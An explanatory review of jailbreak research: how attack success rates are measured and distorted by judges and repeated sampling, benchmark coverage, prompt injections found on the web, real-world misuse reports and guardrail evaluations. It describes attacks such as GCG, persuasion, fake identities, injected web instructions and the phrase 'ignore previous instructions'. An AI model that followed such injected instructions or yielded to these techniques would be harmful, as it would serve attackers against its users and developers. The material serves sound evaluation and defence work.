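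Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. The threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which kinds of request matter, and what the attacker knows and can do. Researchers also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Two ASRs can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, unlike a two-year and a three-year survival rate, and if the requests and the judge measure those probabilities accurately.

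### 392 tries against one

One of their examples of a failed comparison involves Generation Exploitation, a 2023 attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model selects words. Its inventors reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG. They ran GCG for 500 search steps on each request and then generated one response. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to select the most promising one.

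The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, and the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 does. If each attempt at a request has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392, although the attack has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries, using strings it had already built during its search.

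They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, this time drawing 49 responses under every setting. The ASR for a single response stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and drawing 49 responses turned those small chances into successes. The attack's inventors had concluded that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. The rerun showed little sign of that for a single response, except at the most random settings.

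### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula applies to one request at a time. The average over a benchmark also depends on how an attack's chance of success varies across requests. Suppose attack A always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance of working on every request.

| Attempts per request | ASR of attack A | ASR of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
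| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 15 | 20% | 54% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

Attack A is better for someone who gets one attempt before being banned, and attack B for someone who can keep trying.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request had a lower ASR against GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, another attack, with one attempt, but a higher one with 15. They model how the chance of success varies across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N* raised to the power −α, where α describes how many requests are nearly impossible to break. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts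 to within about two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier work that reported a similar power law for Best-of-N.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many responses each could generate per request. One attack, DeepInception, wraps a request in nested layers of fiction, while the other rephrases the request repeatedly. The rephrasing attack initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception, but it could generate up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception generated one. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rephrasing attack 16%.

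The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so it had fewer starting points. DeepInception's result is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have given an ASR of about 85%. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others, but with only 50 requests, random variation could explain part of the gap.

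### Empty successes

A higher ASR can also come from a more generous judge. Souly and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's answers to requests in Scots Gaelic were mostly useless, called such results "empty jailbreaks". They blamed judges that count any response without a refusal as a success. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are:

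Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer therefore scores close to zero even though the model did not refuse.

To check the scores, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses, which came from 17 attacks and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the judge from another benchmark, HarmBench, each overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5, the phrase search's ranking of attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them lower. The correlation for StrongREJECT was 0.85.

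Empty successes may be common because attacks can make a model less capable as well as more willing. An encoded request, for instance, may get past the safety training but also be harder for the model to answer well. Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to ordinary multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. They found that the attacks that best prevented refusals of harmful requests tended to lower its test scores the most, and they saw the same pattern in the answers of a model without safety training.

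Most of the 37 attacks scored substantially lower on StrongREJECT than in the papers that introduced them. Part of the drop comes from the change of scale, because StrongREJECT gives only partial credit to some answers that an attack success rate counts as full successes. Some of the models were also newer. The models were still vulnerable despite the low scores, because an attacker who tried all 37 attacks on each request and kept the best answer would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models tested.

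### Different judges, different winners

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect measured success rates. They ran eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests, and judged the results with a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and a language model, Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table shows each attack's average ASR over the three models.

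| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model refines the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
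| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack ranked first by two scoring methods and last by the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal, but they didn't answer the request either.

The ranking of GCG and AutoDAN also depends on the judge. GCG was slightly ahead under the search for refusal phrases, well ahead under the classifier, and ten points behind under StrongREJECT's instructions. A paper introducing AutoDAN could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss over GCG using the same attacks, models and requests. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, so it wasn't simply a stricter or looser version of the other judges.

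Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used three small open models, ran the full experiment once and did not check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels. They do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Qwen3-30B also wrote PAP's persuasive requests and helped guide PAIR, so its verdicts may be biased towards attacks it helped to create. That concern is greatest for PAP, which scored 100% on Vicuna. The eight attacks also had different numbers of attempts, so the table is better evidence about judges than about which attack is best.

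### How often are judges wrong?

When judges disagree, comparing them with human labels can help show which is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* does this for six popular judges on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT was second on both. However, the two sets came from the papers that introduced JADES and another of the judges, so they may be based on the same assumptions as those judges.

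A measured ASR can be nearly right even when many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The second set contained 330 responses without refusals, of which people considered 73 successful. The accuracy figures that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* gives for JailbreakBench's judge imply that it counted 85 as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successes. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the measured ASR would be 26%, fairly close to the 22% based on human verdicts. They may not cancel out in a comparison between attacks if one attack produces more of the responses that the judge misclassifies.

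Chouldechova and colleagues express this as a formula:

Expected ASR = (true success rate × share of successes caught) + (true failure rate × share of failures wrongly passed)

In one example, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly labels about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, the judge identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, giving an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. For the second, it identifies 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, giving an expected ASR of 46%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point difference. The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model, so a paper that reports only a judge's overall accuracy has not shown that its comparison is sound.

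Repeated attempts make it much more likely that a judge will wrongly credit an attack with success on a request. If a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 40% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 and drew 100 responses to each. Every request had at least one response without a refusal phrase, but only half had a success when judged by StrongREJECT's instructions. An informal manual check found successes for about 42%. None of the unaltered requests had succeeded on that model in the main test, which drew one response to each, so repetition seems to have produced some real successes as well as many false ones.

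*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses from five attacks and four models, using 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of apparent successes that were real.

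These judges did so much worse than those in the six-judge comparison partly because their test was harder. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. Still, the hard cases matter most for an attack like Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts at each request and needs only one to pass. The correction removes false successes but cannot restore real ones that the first judge missed, so the corrected ASRs may be too low.

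### Seventeen attacks under one set of rules

Having a single team run all the attacks can make comparisons fairer. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with the same 160 questions. An earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), gives detailed results for eight models. In that version, most attacks could change each request up to 50 times, GCG could run for 500 search steps, and GPT-4 judged all the results.

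The newer attacks did not consistently beat the older ones. On the five open models, GCG had an average attack success rate of 57%. LAA, a later attack that combines a written template with random search, averaged 85%. AdvPrompter, also published after GCG, averaged 34%, lower than the 40% for plain requests with no attack. The team suggest that AdvPrompter did badly partly because they ran it with a small language model. Three attacks based on encoding or translation also averaged less than plain requests across all eight models, though some of them worked well on GPT-4.

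A plain-request ASR of 40% suggests a problem with the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers harmless questions is behaving as its developer intends, so the study's ASRs overstate how unsafe the models are. Easy questions also make it harder to tell strong attacks from weak ones, since even a weak attack can get an answer.

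In the original study, each plain request had only one attempt, while most attacks had about 50. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 and drew 50 responses to each, with the sampling randomness set high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study reported 88% for LAA on that model and 56% for GCG. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, and the high randomness may have produced some incoherent responses that judges wrongly count as successes. But the result gives strong reason to ask whether a complicated attack does better than sending the same request many times.

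### Counting the cost

Attacks with equal ASRs can require very different amounts of work. In *JailbreakRadar*'s earlier version, GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes to process the 160 questions, while LAA took 513. Running times depend on the hardware and on delays at outside services, so *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. The total includes the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge, with roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) a model processes.

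On a version of the Tulu 3 model without safety training, three attacks all reached an ASR of 100% within ten steps. To succeed on half the requests, GCG needed an average of 59.3 trillion operations per request, PAIR 11.2 trillion, and a set of fixed templates 9.2 trillion. GCG needs more computation because each step tests 128 candidate strings. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with safety training, PAIR had an ASR of 97% and the templates 94%, but the templates succeeded on half the requests with about 40% less computation.

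These figures depend on how attackers use each method. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which other studies run for 250 or 500 steps. An attacker can also build strings on one model and reuse them on another. This saves computation, but it worked on only 15% of requests in this study.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model, because each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. Their measure reduces the credit for a success according to how many extra calls it took:

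Credit for a success = 1 − *c* × (extra calls ÷ maximum extra calls)²

The size of the penalty, *c*, is 0.2, so even the slowest success keeps 80% of its credit. On a Mistral model, PAIR beat PAP by 31% to 25% before the discount and trailed by 24.8% to 25% after it. That reversal depends on the choice of *c*, since PAIR would have stayed ahead at 0.19 or less. PAIR used its whole budget of calls every time, so its score fell by exactly a fifth on all three models, and the new measure adds no information about PAIR beyond the ASR.

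To combine an attack's success rate and the number of calls or operations it uses into a single score, researchers must choose how heavily to penalise extra calls or operations, and they could choose a penalty that favours their own attack. A graph of attack success rate (ASR) against the number of calls or operations needs no penalty, and lets readers compare attacks at the limit that fits the attacker they worry about.

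### How much of a gain could be measurement?

When researchers compare a new attack's success rate with one copied from an earlier paper, differences in the judge, the requests and the number of attempts could account for a gain of almost any size. A gain is more credible if they run both attacks themselves with the same judge and requests, but it could still come from giving the new attack more attempts or from judge errors that favor it. None of these studies measured what share of published gains would remain under a fair comparison.

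Some large gains in success rate probably would show that a new attack is better. LAA led GCG by 28 points when one team tested both with the same judge. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was measured by exact string matching, which ruled out judging errors.

Showing that a small gain is real takes much more evidence than showing that a large one is. Suppose two attacks score 70% and 80%, each on a different random sample of 50 requests. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the ten-point gain could easily be chance. Testing both attacks on the same requests usually reduces the margin, because an unusually easy set then raises both scores. It doesn't correct for a biased judge or an unequal number of attempts.

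A fair comparison would use requests that clearly break a stated policy and run both attacks on the same version of the same model. It would allow each attack the same number of responses from the model and report any other computation separately. As a baseline, it would send the same requests without an attack, with the same number of attempts. People would check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each attack, including some of the responses it marked as failures. The judge that gives the final score would differ from any judge the attack uses to guide its search.

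Most of this is extra work for authors, and much of it could shrink the gain they hope to report. Saving every response would take less work and would let other researchers apply a new judge or recalculate the ASR for fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They ran their own experiments because the available records were not detailed enough to correct the original comparisons.

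## Do the attacks studied match the threats that deployed systems face?

An attack that beats GCG in a fair comparison still matters little in practice unless someone might use it, or something like it, against a real system. Deployed systems also face attacks that don't involve harmful text. A company with a customer-service chatbot may worry less about an offensive answer than about someone stealing customer data or running up its computing bill. Iyer and colleagues, who counted how often researchers discuss GCG, also checked how much of this range of attacks the best-known benchmarks test.

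### A grid of goals and techniques

They sorted attack types into a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques. The goals come from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that security engineers use to examine a system. The grid omits two STRIDE threats, spoofing and repudiation, because the team judged that they do not apply to attacks on a running model.

An attack belongs in the first row of the table below, getting harmful text, if it succeeds once the model writes something, such as the code for a piece of malware. It belongs in the second row, hijacking a system, if the model has to do something, such as run the code.

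Each technique corresponds to the defence it gets around. Persuasion defeats safety training, obfuscation defeats input filters, and indirect injection exploits a model's failure to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. GCG is a search method, so the team classified it by what it produces. Its odd strings of characters get past filters and lead to harmful text, which puts it under obfuscation in the first row.

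The numbers in the table are attack types, and the words "full" and "partial" mark the cells that three major benchmarks cover.

| Goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get harmful text | 78 (partial) | 108 (full) | 125 (full) | 53 (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack a system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (full) | 0 |
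| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (full) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Many placements are judgement calls. When two experts independently sorted 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time and disagreed most about attacks that steal information. This may explain the cell that has full coverage but no attack types. Two benchmarks test whether hidden instructions can make a model leak data, but the taxonomy probably lists similar attacks under hijacking.

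### Six cells out of 24

HarmBench, which runs 18 attack methods, covers four cells, all in the row for harmful text. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents' tools return, and both cover the same two cells. Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells, because they too test only whether a model will produce harmful text.

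None of the six covers attacks meant to disrupt a service. One such attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service's throughput to 1% of its capacity with only five requests a minute. Another, OverThink, makes models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks answers for harmful content would score OverThink as a failed attack. To detect it, the benchmark would have to record tokens, delays and costs.

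All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, so the audit does not rule out that such a test exists today. Iyer and colleagues themselves cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper that measures how ordinary-looking prompts make models produce far too much text. BenchOverflow weakens the claim that disruption has no standard test, though it will become a standard only if other researchers adopt it.

### Equal cells or equal attack types?

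The figure of 6 in 24 treats every cell as equally important. An obvious objection is that some cells contain over 100 known attack types and others contain one or none. Both ways of counting fit the same formula:

Coverage = total weight of the covered cells ÷ total weight of all cells

| Weight of each cell | Full or partial coverage | Full coverage only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 ÷ 24 = 25% | 4 ÷ 24 = 17% |
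| Number of attack types | 409 ÷ 507 = 81% | 278 ÷ 507 = 55% |

Iyer and colleagues report the weighted figure as about 80% but reject it as a measure of coverage. They argue that it reflects how much attention researchers have given a threat, rather than how important the threat is. Disruption has few attack types because few people have studied it. A benchmark that tests 50 ways of eliciting an insult does not help a company facing an attack on its computing budget.

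The argument is sound, and the weighted figure has another problem. It counts every attack type in a covered cell, including those no benchmark tests. HarmBench gets full credit for obfuscation because it runs ten methods that search for effective strings or prompts, but none of them uses a cipher or a translation, both classic ways to disguise a request. The 81% is the share of attack types that fall in a cell where a benchmark tests at least one type, and the share that benchmarks test is much smaller.

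But equal weights are just as arbitrary. Most attacks on a model's internals require access to its parameters, so they matter a great deal to the developer of an open model but hardly at all to a company whose customers can only send messages. The percentage also depends on how finely the grid divides attacks. The three benchmarks cover three of the four goals (75%) and five of the six techniques (83%), and coverage looks low only when the grid pairs each goal with each technique. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser grid would give a higher percentage, but point out that the row for disruption would be empty however they grouped the techniques.

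That empty row is more informative than either percentage. To measure risk, someone would have to weight each cell in the grid by how often attackers try it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Studies of real use give a few hints about how often attackers try each one.

### Two million conversations

For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million chatbot conversations. Most came from the general public, and the rest included two sets from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference. The paper compares jailbreak attempts with normal conversations in a sample of about 104,000, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses.

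In 33 of 36 comparisons, the difference fell below the team's threshold for even a small effect. The largest difference was in length. A randomly chosen message from one group would be longer than one from the other only about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, which challenges the idea of an arms race between increasingly elaborate attacks and defences.

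However, the study uses an unusual definition of a jailbreak. It counts a conversation as an attempt if software rates the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the model's reply is toxic too. This definition includes insulting a chatbot but may miss a polite request for help with a crime. The software would probably not rate a request in a cipher as toxic either, so the most complex attacks are among the most likely to be placed in the normal group. Creo and colleagues chose the definition because intent is hard to measure at this scale, but it makes the main result nearly useless for judging how complex real jailbreaks are.

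Their result about change over time is more useful. In the only collection whose dates cover a long enough period, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages hardly changed. The team attributes the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggests that developers reduced one kind of bad output for ordinary users, regardless of what researchers were studying.

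### Instructions hidden in web pages

The evidence on prompt injection is better because anyone can search the public web for it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Checking the matches by hand or in groups confirmed 15,387 injections.

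The most common aim was disruption, the goal that none of the six benchmarks tests. It accounted for 8,894 injections, compared with 4,093 meant to protect a site's data, 3,096 meant to detect bots, and 1,521 meant to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 were meant to steal information. Some injections have more than one aim.

These numbers seem to support Iyer and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks, but most of the disruption is much milder than the attacks they have in mind. The most common template, used 3,504 times, tells the model to return random numbers. Site owners placed 78% of all the injections, and the main targets were programs that collect web content, so many of the injections that AI companies would see as attacks are probably publishers' defences against having their work copied.

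Hidden instructions are also rare. In the main web collection, the team found them on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. The true number must be higher, since a keyword search misses injections with unexpected wording. The search is also more likely to find crude attacks, because a careful attacker would avoid the best-known phrases. When the team tested injections on 13 models summarising web pages, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models given plain text, and rates fell to about 1% or less when the models were given the page's structure.

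Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026 after searching the same public archive of web pages. It used Gemini and then human reviewers to remove false alarms. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages telling AI agents to go away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute numbers.

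The security company Forcepoint also studied injections on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several sites pointed to "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections. People copying a template from a blog post would produce the same pattern, so reuse is weak evidence of organised crime.

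These searches cover only public pages. Google forecast a significant rise in targeted attacks on companies' AI systems in 2026. An attacker targeting a particular company could put malicious instructions in an email or a shared document, where these searches would not find them, so the searches can't confirm or refute the forecast.

### False identities and many accounts

Companies that run AI models can also see how people misuse them. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers and state-backed operations, reported that some attackers posed as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions to try to get past models' safeguards.

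Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives more examples. One group looking for flaws in router software told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. A malicious Android app called PROMPTSPY gave Gemini a harmless-sounding role, then used it to work out where to tap on the victim's screen.

Such methods belong under persuasion in the grid, where the taxonomy lists 108 attack types and HarmBench has full coverage. In this respect, researchers are studying what attackers do, but the requests differ. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, whereas a genuine security auditor could send the same message about router software as a hacker. No judge could tell from the text alone whether an answer to that message was a successful jailbreak. The judge would need information about the user, such as who they are and what else they have asked for, which benchmarks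 made up of separate requests do not supply.

Attackers also work to get access. The May report describes automated systems that register new accounts to avoid usage limits, and a group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. A benchmark that scores each request separately would miss the pattern across requests, which may be the clearest sign of misuse.

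The November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes one system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. In these cases, AI is the attacker's tool instead of the target, and the attacker needs a jailbreak only if the model has safeguards that would make it refuse.

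Misuse reports are also biased. Google can describe only the misuse it notices, and a false identity in plain English is easier to notice than an attack that leaves no obvious trace. Google also sells security services, which gives it some reason to emphasise threats. It describes striking cases but doesn't report how many attempts it saw or what share succeeded, so its reports show that a method is in use but not how common it is.

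### What access do attackers have?

A research attack can also be unrealistic because it assumes the attacker knows or can do too much. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could do to their systems. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and covered six older kinds of attack, such as altering training data or making a model misclassify an image. It excluded people who only used tools like ChatGPT, so it provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks.

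The survey found that all six kinds of attack were possible on some real systems, but that researchers often assumed attackers had too much access. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack that makes a model misclassify its input, while 34.6% gave them the access needed for a black-box attack of this kind.

The number of queries was another mismatch. Eight of 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most of those who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. This comparison understates the research's relevance, since an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems with higher limits. Grosse and colleagues point out that nearly 29% of the systems allowed at least 100.

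For jailbreaks, the access that researchers assume is often more realistic. Anyone can send messages to a public chatbot, and anyone can download an open model and run GCG on it. Banning abusive users may not stop attacks that need hundreds of attempts, because attackers can create new accounts automatically. A realistic threat model would therefore limit the attacker's money and time as well as the number of attempts per account.

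Practitioners' fears are another guide to which threats matter. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey, found that companies most feared poisoning, which means tampering with training data. Iyer and colleagues' grid omits poisoning, though their papers mentioned 414 types of attack on training. Companies reported this fear before ChatGPT was released, and fear of an attack isn't evidence that it happens often. But a company that relied only on the grid would overlook poisoning.

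### Ahead of attackers or behind them?

Research is furthest ahead of observed attacks in studying data theft through hidden instructions. InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases for it, while Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts on the public web. This work may still be useful, because developers need time to build defences before an attack becomes common. Google expects injections to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attacks get cheaper.

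Automated search may be another area where research is ahead of attackers. Researchers mention GCG more than any other attack, whereas the methods Google describes for getting past safeguards are false identities and invented stories. Attackers have little reason to run a search that takes a lot of computing power if a plausible story works. But if someone used GCG on an open model on their own computer, no AI company would see it, so its absence from these reports doesn't show that attackers ignore it.

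Research seems to lag on misuse spread across many requests and accounts, and on attacks that raise costs or slow a service down. It may also lag on threats to the software around a model. The May 2026 report describes criminals who tampered with AI software packages to break into the networks of organisations that installed them. Such an attack needs no prompt, so it doesn't fit in the grid.

None of these sources measures damage, and the threats could rank quite differently by damage than by frequency. The 13 attempts at data theft mostly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' records. One successful theft could do more harm than thousands of web pages that make a scraper return random numbers.

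## How do well-known attacks shape the defences that are built?

Developers can only prepare for attacks they know about, and famous ones are the easiest to find. Researchers who publish an attack often release its code or a set of prompts. Benchmark authors add these to their tests, and defence designers use the benchmarks to adjust their methods and show that they work. Each step is reasonable, but a defence developed this way may score well because it recognises a famous attack and still do little against others.

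GCG began to shape defences within weeks of its release in July 2023. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists two papers from August and September 2023 on filters for unusual text, and an October defence that works mainly against GCG-like strings.

### A filter for strange text

The filters measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

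Perplexity = 1 ÷ ⁿ√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word makes the next easier to predict. GCG's strings tend to have high perplexity because the search chooses tokens for their effect on the target model, whether or not they read like language.

The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. Wang, Ji and colleagues set that limit at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in JailbreakBench. The filter therefore passes all of those requests to the model, which is safety-trained to refuse them, and blocks only less predictable text.

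They tested the filter on a Vicuna model with nine of the most widely used attacks. GCG succeeded 89% of the time without the filter and 3% with it. A paper that reported only those two numbers would make the filter look like a nearly complete solution. But AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 66% of the time either way. The filter passed every prompt from the eight attacks other than GCG, and the average ASR for all nine fell only from 62% to 57%. (The SoK gives the first average as 64.9%, but its nine rates average 62.3%.)

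Three of the nine attacks adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers, so the team had to run them separately for each guardrail. One, TAP, succeeded 53% of the time without the filter and 83% with it. The filter let all of TAP's prompts through, so the rise probably came from differences between runs. Moderate gaps between guardrails on these three attacks may therefore be weak evidence that one guardrail is better than another.

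The filter was unreliable even against GCG. GCG tailors its strings to one model, and the filter let through 4% of the prompts made for Vicuna but 62% of those made for Llama 3. This mattered less because most of the strings failed against Llama 3 anyway. GCG succeeded against it 13% of the time without the filter and 10% with it.

A developer could still sensibly use the filter as one layer among several, because it added almost no delay and raised fewer false alarms than any other guardrail in the study. How much it helps depends on how many real attackers use GCG-like strings, and the misuse Google has described mostly involves false identities and invented stories.

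SmoothLLM, the defence from October 2023, exploits another peculiarity of GCG's strings, that small changes tend to ruin them. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some of the characters in each, and compares the model's responses. This cut GCG's success rate from 89% to 14% on Vicuna and from 13% to 2% on Llama 3. But on Llama 3, the average success rate for all nine attacks rose from 24% to 30%. Nearly all of that rise came from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several messages. Its success rate rose from 23% to 89%, possibly because of how the test combined SmoothLLM's responses.

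### Better guardrails and their costs

Newer guardrails use a language model to judge what a prompt or response means, so they depend less on what an attack looks like. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against Vicuna with different guardrails. DrAttack hides a request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and adjust a conversation.

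| Guardrail | GCG | AutoDAN | DrAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 66% | 78% | 96% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 66% | 78% | 99% |
| SmoothLLM | 14% | 52% | 41% | 98% |
| Prompt Guard (a small classifier) | 2% | 24% | 77% | 98% |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 1% | 1% | 33% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 0% | 2% | 15% | 94% |

All five guardrails greatly reduced GCG's success rate, so a test using only GCG would hardly distinguish them. They differed much more on DrAttack. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before judging it, gave the best protection overall, with an average attack success rate of 16% across the nine attacks. This is good evidence that a defence can generalise beyond the best-known attacks.

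None of the guardrails reliably stopped X-Teaming, which succeeded at least 90% of the time against every guardrail tested on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff, which looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal calculations, held it to 64% on Llama 3. X-Teaming's ability to adapt can't be the whole explanation, because TAP also adapts and succeeded only 5% of the time against GuardReasoner. X-Teaming also spreads its attack over a conversation, which probably matters too. Some guardrails examined both sides of the conversation and still failed.

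Wang, Ji and colleagues also tested the guardrails that use language models on 203 examples of prompt injection. The injections did not make the guardrails abandon their task, but the guardrails were only modestly successful at detecting them. A guardrail with excellent scores on jailbreaks may therefore miss instructions hidden in the web pages and emails that a company's AI agents read.

Better protection also had drawbacks. GuardReasoner used the most memory and, when checking prompts, caused the longest delays. Most of the other guardrails added no more than about half a second. In a test with 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, one version of a guardrail called SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22%. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it checked only the prompt, but less than 5% when it could also see the response. Checking the response takes longer because it can't start until the model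 finishes writing.

Wang, Ji and colleagues ranked the guardrails by averaging five equally weighted scores: attack success, the share of attacks let through, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard came first, even though it let through about 60% of attacks on average. GuardReasoner reduced attack success the most, but when checking prompts it came last, below the perplexity filter. A company protecting a shopping assistant might agree with that order, but one worried about help with biological weapons would not. The team acknowledges that the best choice depends on where a developer will use the guardrail.

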